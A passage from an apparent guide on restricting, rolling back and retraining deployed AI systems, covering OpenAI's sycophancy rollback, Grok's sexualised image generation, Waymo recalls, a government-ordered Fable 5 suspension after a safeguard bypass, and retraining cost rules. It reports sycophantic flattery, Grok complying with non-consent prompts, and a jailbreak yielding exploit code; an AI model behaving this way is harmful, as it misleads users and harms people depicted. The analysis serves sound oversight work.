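OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Users therefore had the faulty version for more than three days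 before the first correction, and some for about five days in total.

When OpenAI published this account on 2 May, it had only an early assessment of the cause. Several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI could roll back the system without confirming the cause because the old version contained none of the changes.

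Some expert testers had also warned OpenAI before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly identified sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on those results and later called that the wrong decision.

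The good metrics were a poor reason to dismiss the testers' remarks, since no launch evaluation measured sycophancy. The remarks were vague and look more decisive in hindsight than they could have at the time, but delaying a routine update for another week of testing would have done little harm. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. An insurer could similarly pause an update if, say, three experienced handlers independently report that the refusals have become strange.

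### Restrictions that leave another route open

A restriction can fail because it covers only some of the ways to reach a function. A recent example is xAI's limits on Grok, its chatbot built into the social network X.

Grok had been producing sexualised images of people, including minors, for several days by 2 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that xAI limited image editing to paying users on 9 January and that X restricted Grok's ability to digitally undress real people five days later. The first restriction came a week after the French government publicly called the content illegal.

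The delay caused considerable harm. Engadget's figure of 3 million images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children, is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). The CCDH used an AI tool to classify a sample and did not look at the prompts, so the total includes images that may not show a real person. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, Grok was producing about 27,000 such images a day.

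The limit to paying users still let subscribers make the same images. xAI argued that it would help hold abusers to account, but critics called it "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). The later block targeted the right behaviour, and X also said it would prevent users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever that is illegal. But the morning after the announcement, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images through a button on X and through Grok's own website and app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*).

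Nine Reuters reporters then asked Grok to alter clothed photographs of themselves and each other, often adding that the subject had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the chatbot complied with 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Grok's public account on X had stopped producing images on the earlier scale, so the restrictions had some effect. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every request when given the same or nearly identical prompts, which suggests a stronger block was technically possible.

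Regulators have been much slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, showed the UK case as still open. In December, Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) treated the European Commission's investigation as undecided too. Vergnolle also points out that X's three annual risk reports under EU law never assessed Grok. A company is unlikely to have a tested way to switch off a feature if it has not recorded the risk.

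Before an organisation announces that a function is off, it should list every route to that function and have someone outside the responsible team try each one using the kind of request that caused the harm.

### How much evidence should restore service

Restoring a system should require more evidence than restricting it, because the system has already failed once and the people who want it back are often the ones who will judge whether the repair worked.

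Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, restricted its cars' use of freeways twice in spring 2026 and set a different condition for lifting the restriction each time. The chronology is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had measures in place to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

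On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. They failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The April measures had evidently not fixed the wider weakness. This time the committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had identified and addressed the root causes. The company decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the software on 16 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the restriction. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June.

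The May condition was stricter and more appropriate, because two sets of events in different cities made a local explanation unlikely. It also inconvenienced passengers more. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that trips could take longer, although the cars still ran on other roads.

Waymo's response to flooding was faster but didn't fully work. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty car encountered a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. By the end of that day, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026), Waymo had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the maps in all 3,791 affected vehicles, although it had no permanent remedy yet. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that several of its cars still met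 floodwater in Atlanta in May, and that Waymo paused service there. The interim limits were better than doing nothing until a remedy was ready, but an organisation that relies on an interim measure has to monitor whether it is working.

A company's statement that it has fixed a fault is weak evidence too. In late 2025 Waymo said that software updates had addressed its cars' illegal passing of school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law. The request was well designed because it covered the dangerous hours and places, left the rest of the service running, and made restoration depend on the cars'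 behaviour.

### A restriction built in before launch

A provider can also restrict a model at launch. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, classifiers checked for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). If a classifier flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. The request itself triggers this kind of restriction, so it takes effect with almost no delay.

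Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. This overall rate doesn't show how unevenly the restriction affected users. The older model handled most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist might have lost the new model for much of her work, while a novelist might never have noticed a change.

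Anthropic began with strict settings so that it could release the model sooner. On 1 September it announced 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Starting strict and loosening later makes sense when a missed attack could do far more damage than a needless interruption. Strict settings still have a commercial cost. The founder of one company that routes requests between models told Axios that the interruptions were part of the reason his customers wanted to rely less on Claude.

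### When someone else controls the switch

Despite the built-in restriction, Anthropic shut off access completely three days later. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5, and to Mythos 5, a less restricted version, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes this as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

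The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a bypass this narrow should not be grounds for recalling a widely used model, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, and each could produce the same demonstration.

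Nearly all public information about how serious the bypass was comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in restoring access. But the company says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so outsiders can't assess the case for the order. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the most useful evidence available because other researchers could check it. If that comparison is right, stopping the system completely did little to reduce the danger, because attackers could have used the other models.

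Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how service returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. A set of US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, with a usage cap on some plans. Anthropic and several partners are now drafting a severity scale for techniques that bypass safeguards. It would score how much capability a bypass adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Agreed severity levels would have given both sides a better basis for choosing between a narrower restriction and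 a stop.

A deployer whose product depended on Fable 5 lost access to the model on a Friday evening without warning. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a deployer that had already tested one as a substitute could have switched that night. The insurer should run its fallback model on a few hundred audited claims each quarter, because an untested substitute may have a higher error rate than the assistant it replaces.

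Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using and copying them. The developer can stop hosting the model, warn people or publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch. Waymo, by contrast, could update all 3,871 cars in its freeway recall within two weeks because it owned every one. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to decide what to do about dangerous capabilities before release. Open weights also give deployers some protection. An insurer that runs its own copy, for example, can keep an old version for as long as it likes, because no provider can withdraw it.

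### When stopping does harm

People and other software come to depend on a system. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* recommends mapping everything that supplies data to a system or uses its output before shutting it down. Its example is a retired fraud detector that keeps sending customers false alarms because someone forgot to switch off one connection. At the claims office, the payment software may rely on a confidence score with every decision. If the assistant stops and the software reads a missing score as zero, it may block every payment, including those handlers have approved by hand.

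The chapter also warns that sudden removal can itself disrupt a business, and suggests briefly running the old and new systems in parallel. This is good advice for planned retirements, but it is often impossible to follow in an emergency. An insurer that suddenly stops the assistant needs a list of the claims that can't wait, such as hotel payments for families who have lost their homes, and needs staff who can take them immediately.

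Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. If such a system isn't performing at an appropriate level, the agency must have a plan to discontinue its use until it complies with the memorandum. If the agency can't adequately reduce the risk, it must safely discontinue the system. The agency must also provide a suitable fail-safe where practicable.

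The memorandum lets each agency decide what level of performance is appropriate, so the duty is only as strict as the agency's own thresholds. The word "safely" also matters, because an agency that switches off a tool for screening disability claims still has to decide those claims, and its plan is incomplete unless it specifies who will do so. The memorandum doesn't bind a private insurer, but the insurer could adopt the same requirement to prepare a plan in advance.

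### A leak, from the first hour to restart

At 10:10, a claimant phones the insurer to say that her decision letter includes a stranger's medical report. The insurer's rules require action after a single leaked record, so the privacy officer has until 11:10 to hold all letters with attachments.

The assistant prepares about 600 such letters a day. Attaching the documents by hand would take handlers three minutes a letter, or 30 staff hours a day, and cost about €1,200 a day. If a leak does €10,000 of harm, the hold is worthwhile as long as the insurer would otherwise expect at least one leak about every eight working days. The privacy officer knows of this leak and of a similar letter that recently came back unopened. That is enough to act on, even though nobody knows the cause.

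At 10:40 she removes the assistant's permission to attach documents and stops the day's printed letters before the post leaves. A colleague tries to send a dummy report by every route. The report can no longer be attached to printed letters, but the customer website uses a separate permission and still accepts it. She closes that route at 10:55. The assistant continues to draft decisions, because nothing suggests the drafts are at fault. She also copies the logs and asks the provider to preserve its own.

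By mid-afternoon, ordinary software has checked the claim number on every attachment from the past six weeks against the number on its letter. Of 18,000 letters, 7 have the wrong document, and all 7 are among the 6,000 sent since the provider updated the model two weeks earlier. If the errors were spread at random over the six weeks, the chance of all 7 falling after the update would be about 1 in 2,200. The update is therefore the main suspected cause, although the insurer may have changed something of its own around the same time. The privacy officer contacts the people affected and begins any notification the law requires.

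On Wednesday the insurer asks for the previous version, which the provider must keep for 90 days under its contract. The provider restores it on Thursday, along with its original instructions and settings. The rollback also brings back a weakness in reading scanned invoices, so handlers check those themselves.

Before the assistant can attach documents again, the insurer has it prepare 30,000 letters from stored claims, with sending switched off. The software finds no mismatches, so the insurer can be 95% confident that the mismatch rate is below about 1 in 10,000. That isn't low enough, because at 3,000 letters a week it would still allow a leak about every three weeks.

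The insurer therefore adds a block that rejects any attachment with the wrong claim number, whatever the assistant does. Testers plant 300 wrong attachments and the block stops them all, which puts its miss rate below about 1%. If the two safeguards fail independently, the leak rate should be no more than roughly one in a million letters, or one leak every six years. But they share a weakness, because a report already filed under the wrong claim number would pass both. Handlers will have to open every medical report before it goes out until the insurer knows how common misfiling is.

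The following Tuesday the assistant resumes with 5% of the letters, about 30 a day. If the original fault were still there and the block had failed, a day's letters would have only about a 3% chance of revealing it. The trial therefore tests whether the permissions, the block and the handlers' checks work together, and the 30,000 stored claims remain the main evidence about the leak rate. Because the head of claims is under pressure to clear the queue, the privacy officer approves each increase. She will remove the permission again within the hour if another wrong report reaches a customer.

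The first week of the hold costs about €6,000 in handlers' time. If the system had kept the permission, it would have sent three or four more medical reports to strangers that week, at the rate of the previous two weeks.

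## Deciding when to retrain

A rollback restores a model that used to work, but if the insurer has since rewritten its rules on storm damage, last month's version will get the new rules wrong too. Retraining means fitting a model again on newer or corrected data and replacing the deployed version with the result. It is usually slow and expensive, and it helps only if the work has changed since the model was trained or if the training data contained mistakes.

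### Checking that the model is at fault

A simple first check is to rerun old claims. The insurer keeps a few hundred audited claims from launch, along with everything the assistant received at the time, and runs each through the current system several times. If drafts that used to be right are now wrong, the model, its instructions or the surrounding software must have changed, because the claims are the same. The remedy is to find the change and undo it. If only new claims fail, the cause is probably a new kind of claim, a new rule, or a fault in the documents that now reach the assistant.

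*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) suggests a way to tell real change from faulty data. Engineers train a small "shadow" model on recent cases only and compare it with the deployed one. If the shadow does much better, conditions have changed and retraining should help. If both do badly, the problem may be in the labels, the input fields or the software that supplies them. The shadow may also do badly because it had too few recent cases, so the test is better at confirming drift than at ruling it out.

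The table lists what the insurer's auditors might find.

| Finding | Probable cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Old claims now fail too | A new model version, instruction or software setting | Undo the change |
| Drafts quote last year's policy | An outdated document in the database the assistant searches | Replace the document |
| Drafts ignore a new rule | Instructions that don't mention it | Rewrite the instructions |
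| Scores are too high, but the drafts are as good as before | Poor calibration | Recalibrate the scores |
| An invoice contains hidden instructions | An attack | Filter inputs and restrict permissions |
| New kinds of claim fail despite correct documents and instructions | A change in the world | Retrain, or switch to a better model |
| Drafts repeat a mistake that handlers made for years | Wrong answers in the training data | Correct the data, then retrain |

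Retraining is the right first remedy only in the bottom two rows. In the other rows, it can make the problem worse. For example, if the database supplies last year's policy and the insurer retrains the model on the correct decisions, the model may learn to ignore the policy it receives, and it will then fail when someone replaces the document.

### Cheaper changes

A deployer that can't retrain someone else's model can usually still change the instructions, the documents the model retrieves and how it uses the model's scores. It can often choose between versions of the model too. Instructions and documents are the easiest to change, and the deployer can reverse such a change within minutes. Changing them works well for facts and rules that a person could write down, such as an insurer's new limit on roof repairs. It is less useful for skills, such as judging from a photograph whether hail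 or age damaged a roof.

A different version of the model may be more capable, but it can also behave differently on tasks the insurer had no complaints about, so it needs the same tests as a retrained model.

Recalibration corrects a model's scores without changing how it ranks cases. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018 to compare recalibration with retraining. Their model predicted which borrowers would default, and they tested it on each year's loans from 2010 onwards. They set the burden of each retraining at 5 units and of each recalibration at 1. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random borrower who defaults than to a random borrower who repays, so random guessing would score 0.5.

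| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Year-to-year volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update on signs of drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration reduced the calibration error almost as much as yearly retraining, at a fifth of the cost, but it did not improve the model's ability to distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. A lender that only needs accurate default rates for its budget could recalibrate, but one that uses the model to choose borrowers would have to retrain.

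Rahman and Tabassum recommend the policy in the bottom row, which recalibrated or retrained depending on the size of the drift and the model's performance. Its results are less impressive than they look. The researchers chose its drift thresholds using the same years on which they tested it, so a lender in 2010 could not have known them. The policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, which costs 7 units. The total of 12 is right only if it includes the initial training, which is not counted for the policy of never updating. The volatility measure also penalizes sudden improvements as much as sudden declines. When the researchers counted only declines, yearly retraining was slightly steadier than this policy.

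### Staleness cost and the decision rule

Staleness cost is the performance an organisation loses by keeping a model trained on old data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) argue in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* that this cost depends on both what people ask the model and how the data have changed. Their example is a property firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If the price of studio flats changes, the firm's model is out of date, but retraining would hardly improve the answers its customers receive.

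They therefore estimate staleness by looking at the model's mistakes on recent cases that resemble each new query:

staleness for one query = average over recent cases of (similarity to the query × loss on that case)

The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The estimate adds up the loss over all current queries, then subtracts the same sum calculated using the model's original training data. Without the subtraction, the estimate would rise whenever customers asked harder questions, even if a new model would do no better on them.

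The subtraction assumes that the task stays equally difficult, as Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) point out in *When to retrain a machine learning model*. If a hailstorm produces claims that any model would get wrong, the estimated staleness will rise even though retraining can't reduce it.

To decide whether to retrain, the organisation compares this loss with the price of a new model. Let *p* be the probability that the work has changed in a way that retraining would fix. Retraining costs *C* whether or not the work has changed. Keeping the old model costs *B* if it has changed, and nothing extra if it has not. Retraining is then cheaper on average if C < p × B, or

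p > C / B

In Katz's rule, *C* is the churn cost, which includes engineers' time, computing and the risk that the new model introduces faults. *B* is the bias cost, the loss from keeping the old model. It should include only losses that retraining would prevent, so errors made while the new model is still in training don't count. In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and an outdated forecast costs $500 a day, so retraining is worthwhile if the firm is sure of the change and expects it to last more than two days.

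An organisation can also use the rule to decide when to accept weaker evidence. Katz recommends starting with a higher *p* around known events such as a product launch or policy change. So a slightly bad audit in the week after the insurer rewrites its storm rules is better grounds for retraining than the same audit in a quiet month.

### Five retraining policies

Few organisations work out the costs afresh every week. Most follow a standing policy, of which there are five main kinds.

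| Policy | Retrain when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | A set time has passed | It is slow after a sudden change and wasteful in quiet periods |
| Drift alarm | A drift test finds a change in the data or errors | It ignores costs, and many changes are harmless |
| Performance limit | The recent error rate crosses a limit | It needs prompt answers, and chance can trigger it |
| Accumulated staleness cost | Extra losses since the last retraining reach a limit | It needs a good estimate of the losses |
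| Learned policy | A model trained on past results predicts a benefit | It needs a history of earlier updates |

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested three cost-aware retraining rules: a limit on current staleness, a limit on accumulated staleness, and a fixed schedule with an interval tuned to the costs. They set each rule's parameters on early data and compared its total cost with that of the best possible schedule in hindsight. With the limit on current staleness, total cost was 8% higher than with the best schedule on electricity price data, 6% higher on flight delay data and 26% higher on forest type data. With ADWIN, a common drift detector that compares newer data with older data, it was 286%, 86% and 74% higher.

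Those totals use the researchers' own staleness formula, which favours rules built on it. Averaged over a range of retraining costs, the staleness limit was less accurate than ADWIN, with 68% against 72% on electricity prices and 66% against 80% on forests. The saving on electricity prices came from retraining about 2 times instead of 20. The method therefore suits an organisation for which retraining is expensive.

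Regol and colleagues forecast performance instead of estimating current staleness. If a model makes *N* predictions in each period, an error costs *e* and retraining costs *c*, the total cost of a schedule is

e × N × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period), where α = c / (e × N)

A simple regression uses data from a few earlier periods to predict how often each existing or future model will be wrong in the periods ahead, and how uncertain that prediction is. The method then compares a bad-case total (the 95th percentile) for retraining now with the same figure for not retraining now, and chooses the option with the lower total.

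Regol and colleagues tested their method on five real datasets and two artificial ones, against three drift detectors and the three rules of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis. It had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and the staleness limit did slightly better on flight delays. Its lead over the next best method ranged from about 0.1% on Yelp reviews to 18% on wildlife photographs. On electricity prices, with the retraining cost set low (α = 0.1), it retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while the staleness limit retrained 0.3 times and reached 66%. The best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%, so the method still retrained too rarely.

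For the insurer, a wrong decision costs €400 and retraining costs €80,000, so α is 80,000 / (400 × 10,000), or 0.02. Regol and colleagues found that drift detectors came closest to the best schedule when α was low, because an unnecessary retraining then wastes little. But the insurer can't rely on α alone, because retraining would lower its error rate by only one or two percentage points, much less than on electricity prices.

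### Where simple schedules hold up

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations of retraining policies. Each policy could retrain the model up to 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model took effect after a delay. The data were artificial streams of 10,000 cases, network traffic that included attacks, and loans. The main change in the data came halfway through and was sudden, gradual or a repeated switch between two patterns. The table gives accuracy after the change on the artificial data, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

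| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| Performance limit | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| Drift alarm (ADWIN) | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never retrain | 49% | 50% | 53% |

The schedule did best after sudden and gradual changes and had the highest average accuracy on both real datasets. With short delays, chance errors triggered the performance limit, which used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. The drift alarm often missed gradual change and left most of its allowance unused. The performance limit did better when switching was frequent, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

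Dasari's experimental design favors scheduled retraining. It has one main change, in the middle, and a strict cap on retraining. A policy that uses up its retrainings early has none left for that change, while a schedule still has about half its allowance. An insurer that can pay for another retraining whenever it needs one doesn't face this limit. The experiment also used a simple linear model, and the correct answers were available immediately. Delayed answers would probably hurt policies that react to errors more than they would hurt a schedule.

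Retraining latency, the time between ordering a new model and putting it into use, can disrupt a retraining schedule. In Dasari's main experiments, the longest latency was 520 cases, while a schedule of 20 retrainings called for one every 500 cases. Because a new retraining couldn't start until the previous one had finished, the system skipped every other one and carried out only about 10. An insurer whose provider needs three weeks to retrain and deploy a model can't usefully schedule retraining every two weeks.

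In another set of runs, the model also learned a little from every new case, and whether and when it was retrained made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. Learning from each case could save a lot of trouble with a simple model that gets prompt, reliable answers to learn from. It is a poor fit for the claims assistant, because those answers arrive late and the assistant's behaviour would change every day without being tested.

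Rahman and Tabassum's results agree with Dasari's more than their conclusions suggest. Yearly retraining also gave the most accurate ranking in their study, and the main advantage of the drift-triggered policy was its lower cost.

Schedules also make sense when performance declines steadily. Suppose the assistant's error rate rises by 0.3 percentage points a quarter. Each week's extra loss is then about €920 higher than the last. If retraining resets the error rate, the interval with the lowest average cost is

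√(2 × retraining cost / weekly growth in the loss) = √(2 × 80,000 / 920) ≈ 13 weeks

After 13 weeks the accumulated extra loss is about €80,000, the price of retraining. Under steady drift, retraining every quarter therefore gives the same dates as retraining whenever the accumulated loss reaches that price. But if the loss suddenly jumps to €56,000 a week, the total passes €80,000 in less than two weeks, while the next quarterly retraining is six or seven weeks away on average. The insurer could combine the two policies by retraining every quarter, or earlier if the accumulated loss reaches €80,000.

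### Learning a policy when answers come late

In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) used a contextual bandit to learn when to update a model that predicts late flight arrivals. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between actions and adjusts its choices according to the rewards it receives. After each batch of 200 flights, the bandit chose whether to update the model. Its reward rose if performance improved and fell with the time spent on updates.

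The bandit updated the model after 1.6% of batches, compared with about 10% for a fixed schedule, and used 88% less computing time. It also had a higher F1 score (0.21 against 0.17), which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of late flights the model identifies. When the researchers delayed the correct answers by up to 10 batches, the bandit kept updating at the same rate.

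These results are weak evidence for using a bandit, because the underlying model did little better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on late and on punctual flights, was about 51% under both the bandit and the schedule, compared with 50% for guessing. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting that every flight would be late would give an F1 score of about 0.30, higher than any policy achieved. In the delay test, F1 was highest with the longest delay and the fewest updates, which makes it doubtful that the updates helped.

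The choice of reward greatly changed the policy. When Valli V and Ji rewarded accuracy instead of F1, the bandit made 169 updates instead of 8, and its F1 score fell from 0.23 to 0.18. An insurer that rewarded a learned policy for speed or fewer complaints could also get frequent retraining without better decisions.

### Training data that make the model worse

The easiest training data to collect are the insurer's own past decisions, but the assistant helped to make them. At an error rate of 3.4%, it produces 340 wrong drafts a week. If handlers correct 6 in every 17, they fix 120, and the other 220 go into the archive as final decisions. A model trained on the archive will learn those 220 errors as correct answers. Testing against the archive would also understate the error rate, at 1.2%, because only the 120 corrected drafts would count as wrong.

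Rahman and Tabassum's dataset contains only loans that lenders granted, so it can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A lender that keeps retraining its model on such data may go on refusing a group without ever collecting the evidence that it was wrong.

Retraining only on known incidents creates a different bias. Suppose the insurer has 100 confirmed complaints, 95 about wrong refusals and 5 about other errors. Claimants rarely complain about overpayments, so a model trained on these cases would learn to pay more often, including when it should refuse. The 100 cases are good for finding a fault and testing a repair, but they are a poor sample of the claims the model handles.

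The random audits are a better source, as long as the auditors decide each claim before seeing the draft. But audits build up slowly. If the storm rules changed four weeks ago and storm claims are a tenth of the total, the audits since then include only about 200 storm claims. The insurer could pay for more audits of storm claims, but it would need to weight them in training so that the new model doesn't overestimate how common storm claims are.

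Training only on recent cases can also erase useful knowledge. In Dasari's loan experiment with continuous learning, the model that was never retrained was right 71.5% of the time after the change, while the model retrained on a schedule was right 70.2% of the time. Dasari attributes the difference to full retraining on a small set of recent cases, which briefly erased what the model had learned earlier. The gap is small, but the insurer should mix older claims into the training data wherever the old rules still apply.

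### Checks before release

A retrained model can perform better on average and still fail on cases the old model handled correctly. Engineers call these failures regressions. To find them, the insurer runs both models on the same claims, none of which the provider used in training.

Suppose the test has 1,000 claims. The old model gets 34 wrong. The new one corrects 20 of those but gets 6 other claims wrong, so it makes 20 errors in total, or 2%. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 6 would occur about one time in 100, so the improvement is probably real.

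But 5 of the 6 new errors are among the 150 injury claims in the test. The old model made 2 errors on those claims, and the new one made 7. This might be chance, especially as the insurer looked at several kinds of claim. The insurer should therefore test the new model on a few hundred more injury claims before release. If the problem is real, it can keep the old model for injury claims and use the new one for everything else. It should also run every past incident through the new model and find out why any recur.

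The insurer should then use the new model for a small share of claims first and keep the old version ready. It should also regularly replace some of the claims in the test set, because the test becomes easier to pass as developers learn what is in it.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally seek new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing it in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement is a serious obstacle to retraining. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe future changes in its original application and then make them without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing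 them, and their likely effects.

National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current guidance to 18 August 2025 and an earlier version to 4 December 2024. In the earlier version, the FDA recommends that the device's maker state what will trigger retraining, such as drift or a certain amount of new data. Developers must not have access to the test data. The maker should compare each new model with both the original device and the last modified version, because comparing it only with the last version would let small declines add up. If a new model fails the agreed criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release that change. The FDA also asks whether there is a plan for returning to an earlier version of the device.

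One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. A new model that meets these conditions can go straight into use. If the maker finds that the new model can also predict instability and wants to advertise this, it must apply again, because the plan contains no tests for prediction.

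Most makers of AI devices don't use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to research reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The plans are therefore more useful as a model of careful preparation than as evidence that agreeing on changes in advance improves safety in practice.

The insurer and its provider could put a similar plan in their contract. It might let the provider retrain the assistant on new storm claims without asking, as long as the new model passes agreed tests on the insurer's claims. The provider would still need the insurer's consent before giving the assistant a new task. The same tests should apply when the provider replaces the underlying model.

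### Whether the insurer should retrain

Suppose an extra audit confirms that the assistant now gets 3.4% of drafts wrong. Corrected instructions haven't helped, and last month's version does no better on new claims. The provider offers to retrain the model for €80,000 and needs three weeks.

Compared with the 2% baseline, the assistant makes 140 more errors a week. At €400 each, they cost €56,000 a week. If the new model restores the baseline, it will recover the €80,000 price of retraining in about 1.4 weeks of use (80,000 / 56,000). During the three weeks before release, the extra errors cost €168,000, more than twice the price of retraining. Each week the insurer spends deciding adds €56,000, so it should be willing to pay up to that much more to get an equally well-tested model a week sooner.

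The retrained model has to stay in use long enough to recover the €80,000 cost of retraining. If the provider plans to replace it with a better version four weeks from now, it will be in use for only one week and save €56,000, so the insurer should wait. If it will be in use for ten weeks, it could save €560,000. By Katz's rule, retraining is worthwhile in that case if it has more than a 14% chance of working (80,000 / 560,000).

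If an error costs €200 instead of €400, retraining pays for itself in 2.9 weeks. If retraining also costs twice as much, it takes 5.7 weeks. If handlers correct 6 in every 17 wrong drafts, the extra errors cost about €36,000 a week, and retraining pays for itself in 2.2 weeks at the original costs. None of these changes would reverse the decision to retrain a model that will be in use for ten weeks.

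The decision would be much less clear without the extra audit. The original 17 errors in 500 are consistent with a true rate as low as 2.1%. At that rate, retraining would save only €4,000 a week and take 20 weeks to pay for itself. The extra audit costs €15,000, about as much as the extra errors cost in two days, and the provider can prepare the training data while the audit runs.

At 3.4%, the assistant is just below the 3.5% limit at which the insurer would hand claims to humans, so the insurer should keep using it while the provider retrains it. The 3.5% limit is the wrong trigger for retraining because it is based on a comparison with people rather than with a better version of the assistant. An insurer that waited for 3.5% before having the assistant retrained could lose €56,000 a week indefinitely.

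This assumes the errors are spread evenly over all claims. Suppose instead that they are concentrated in the 1,000 flood claims that arrive each week, where the error rate has risen from 2% to 16%, while other claims are still at 2%. The overall rate is again 3.4%, but each flood claim now costs an average of €64 in errors, compared with €14 for human handling. Handing only those claims to humans saves €50,000 a week and can start the next day. Retraining would then save only another €6,000 a week and take more than 13 weeks of use to pay for itself, so the insurer could reasonably leave flood claims with its handlers and wait for the provider's next version.

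## Reporting incidents to authorities

An organisation that restricts or retrains a system may also have to tell a public authority what went wrong. As of December 2026, AI-specific laws impose this duty on very few organisations, mainly the developers of the most capable models.

### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Both use the term "serious incident". As Sidhu and colleagues explain, this means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

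- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
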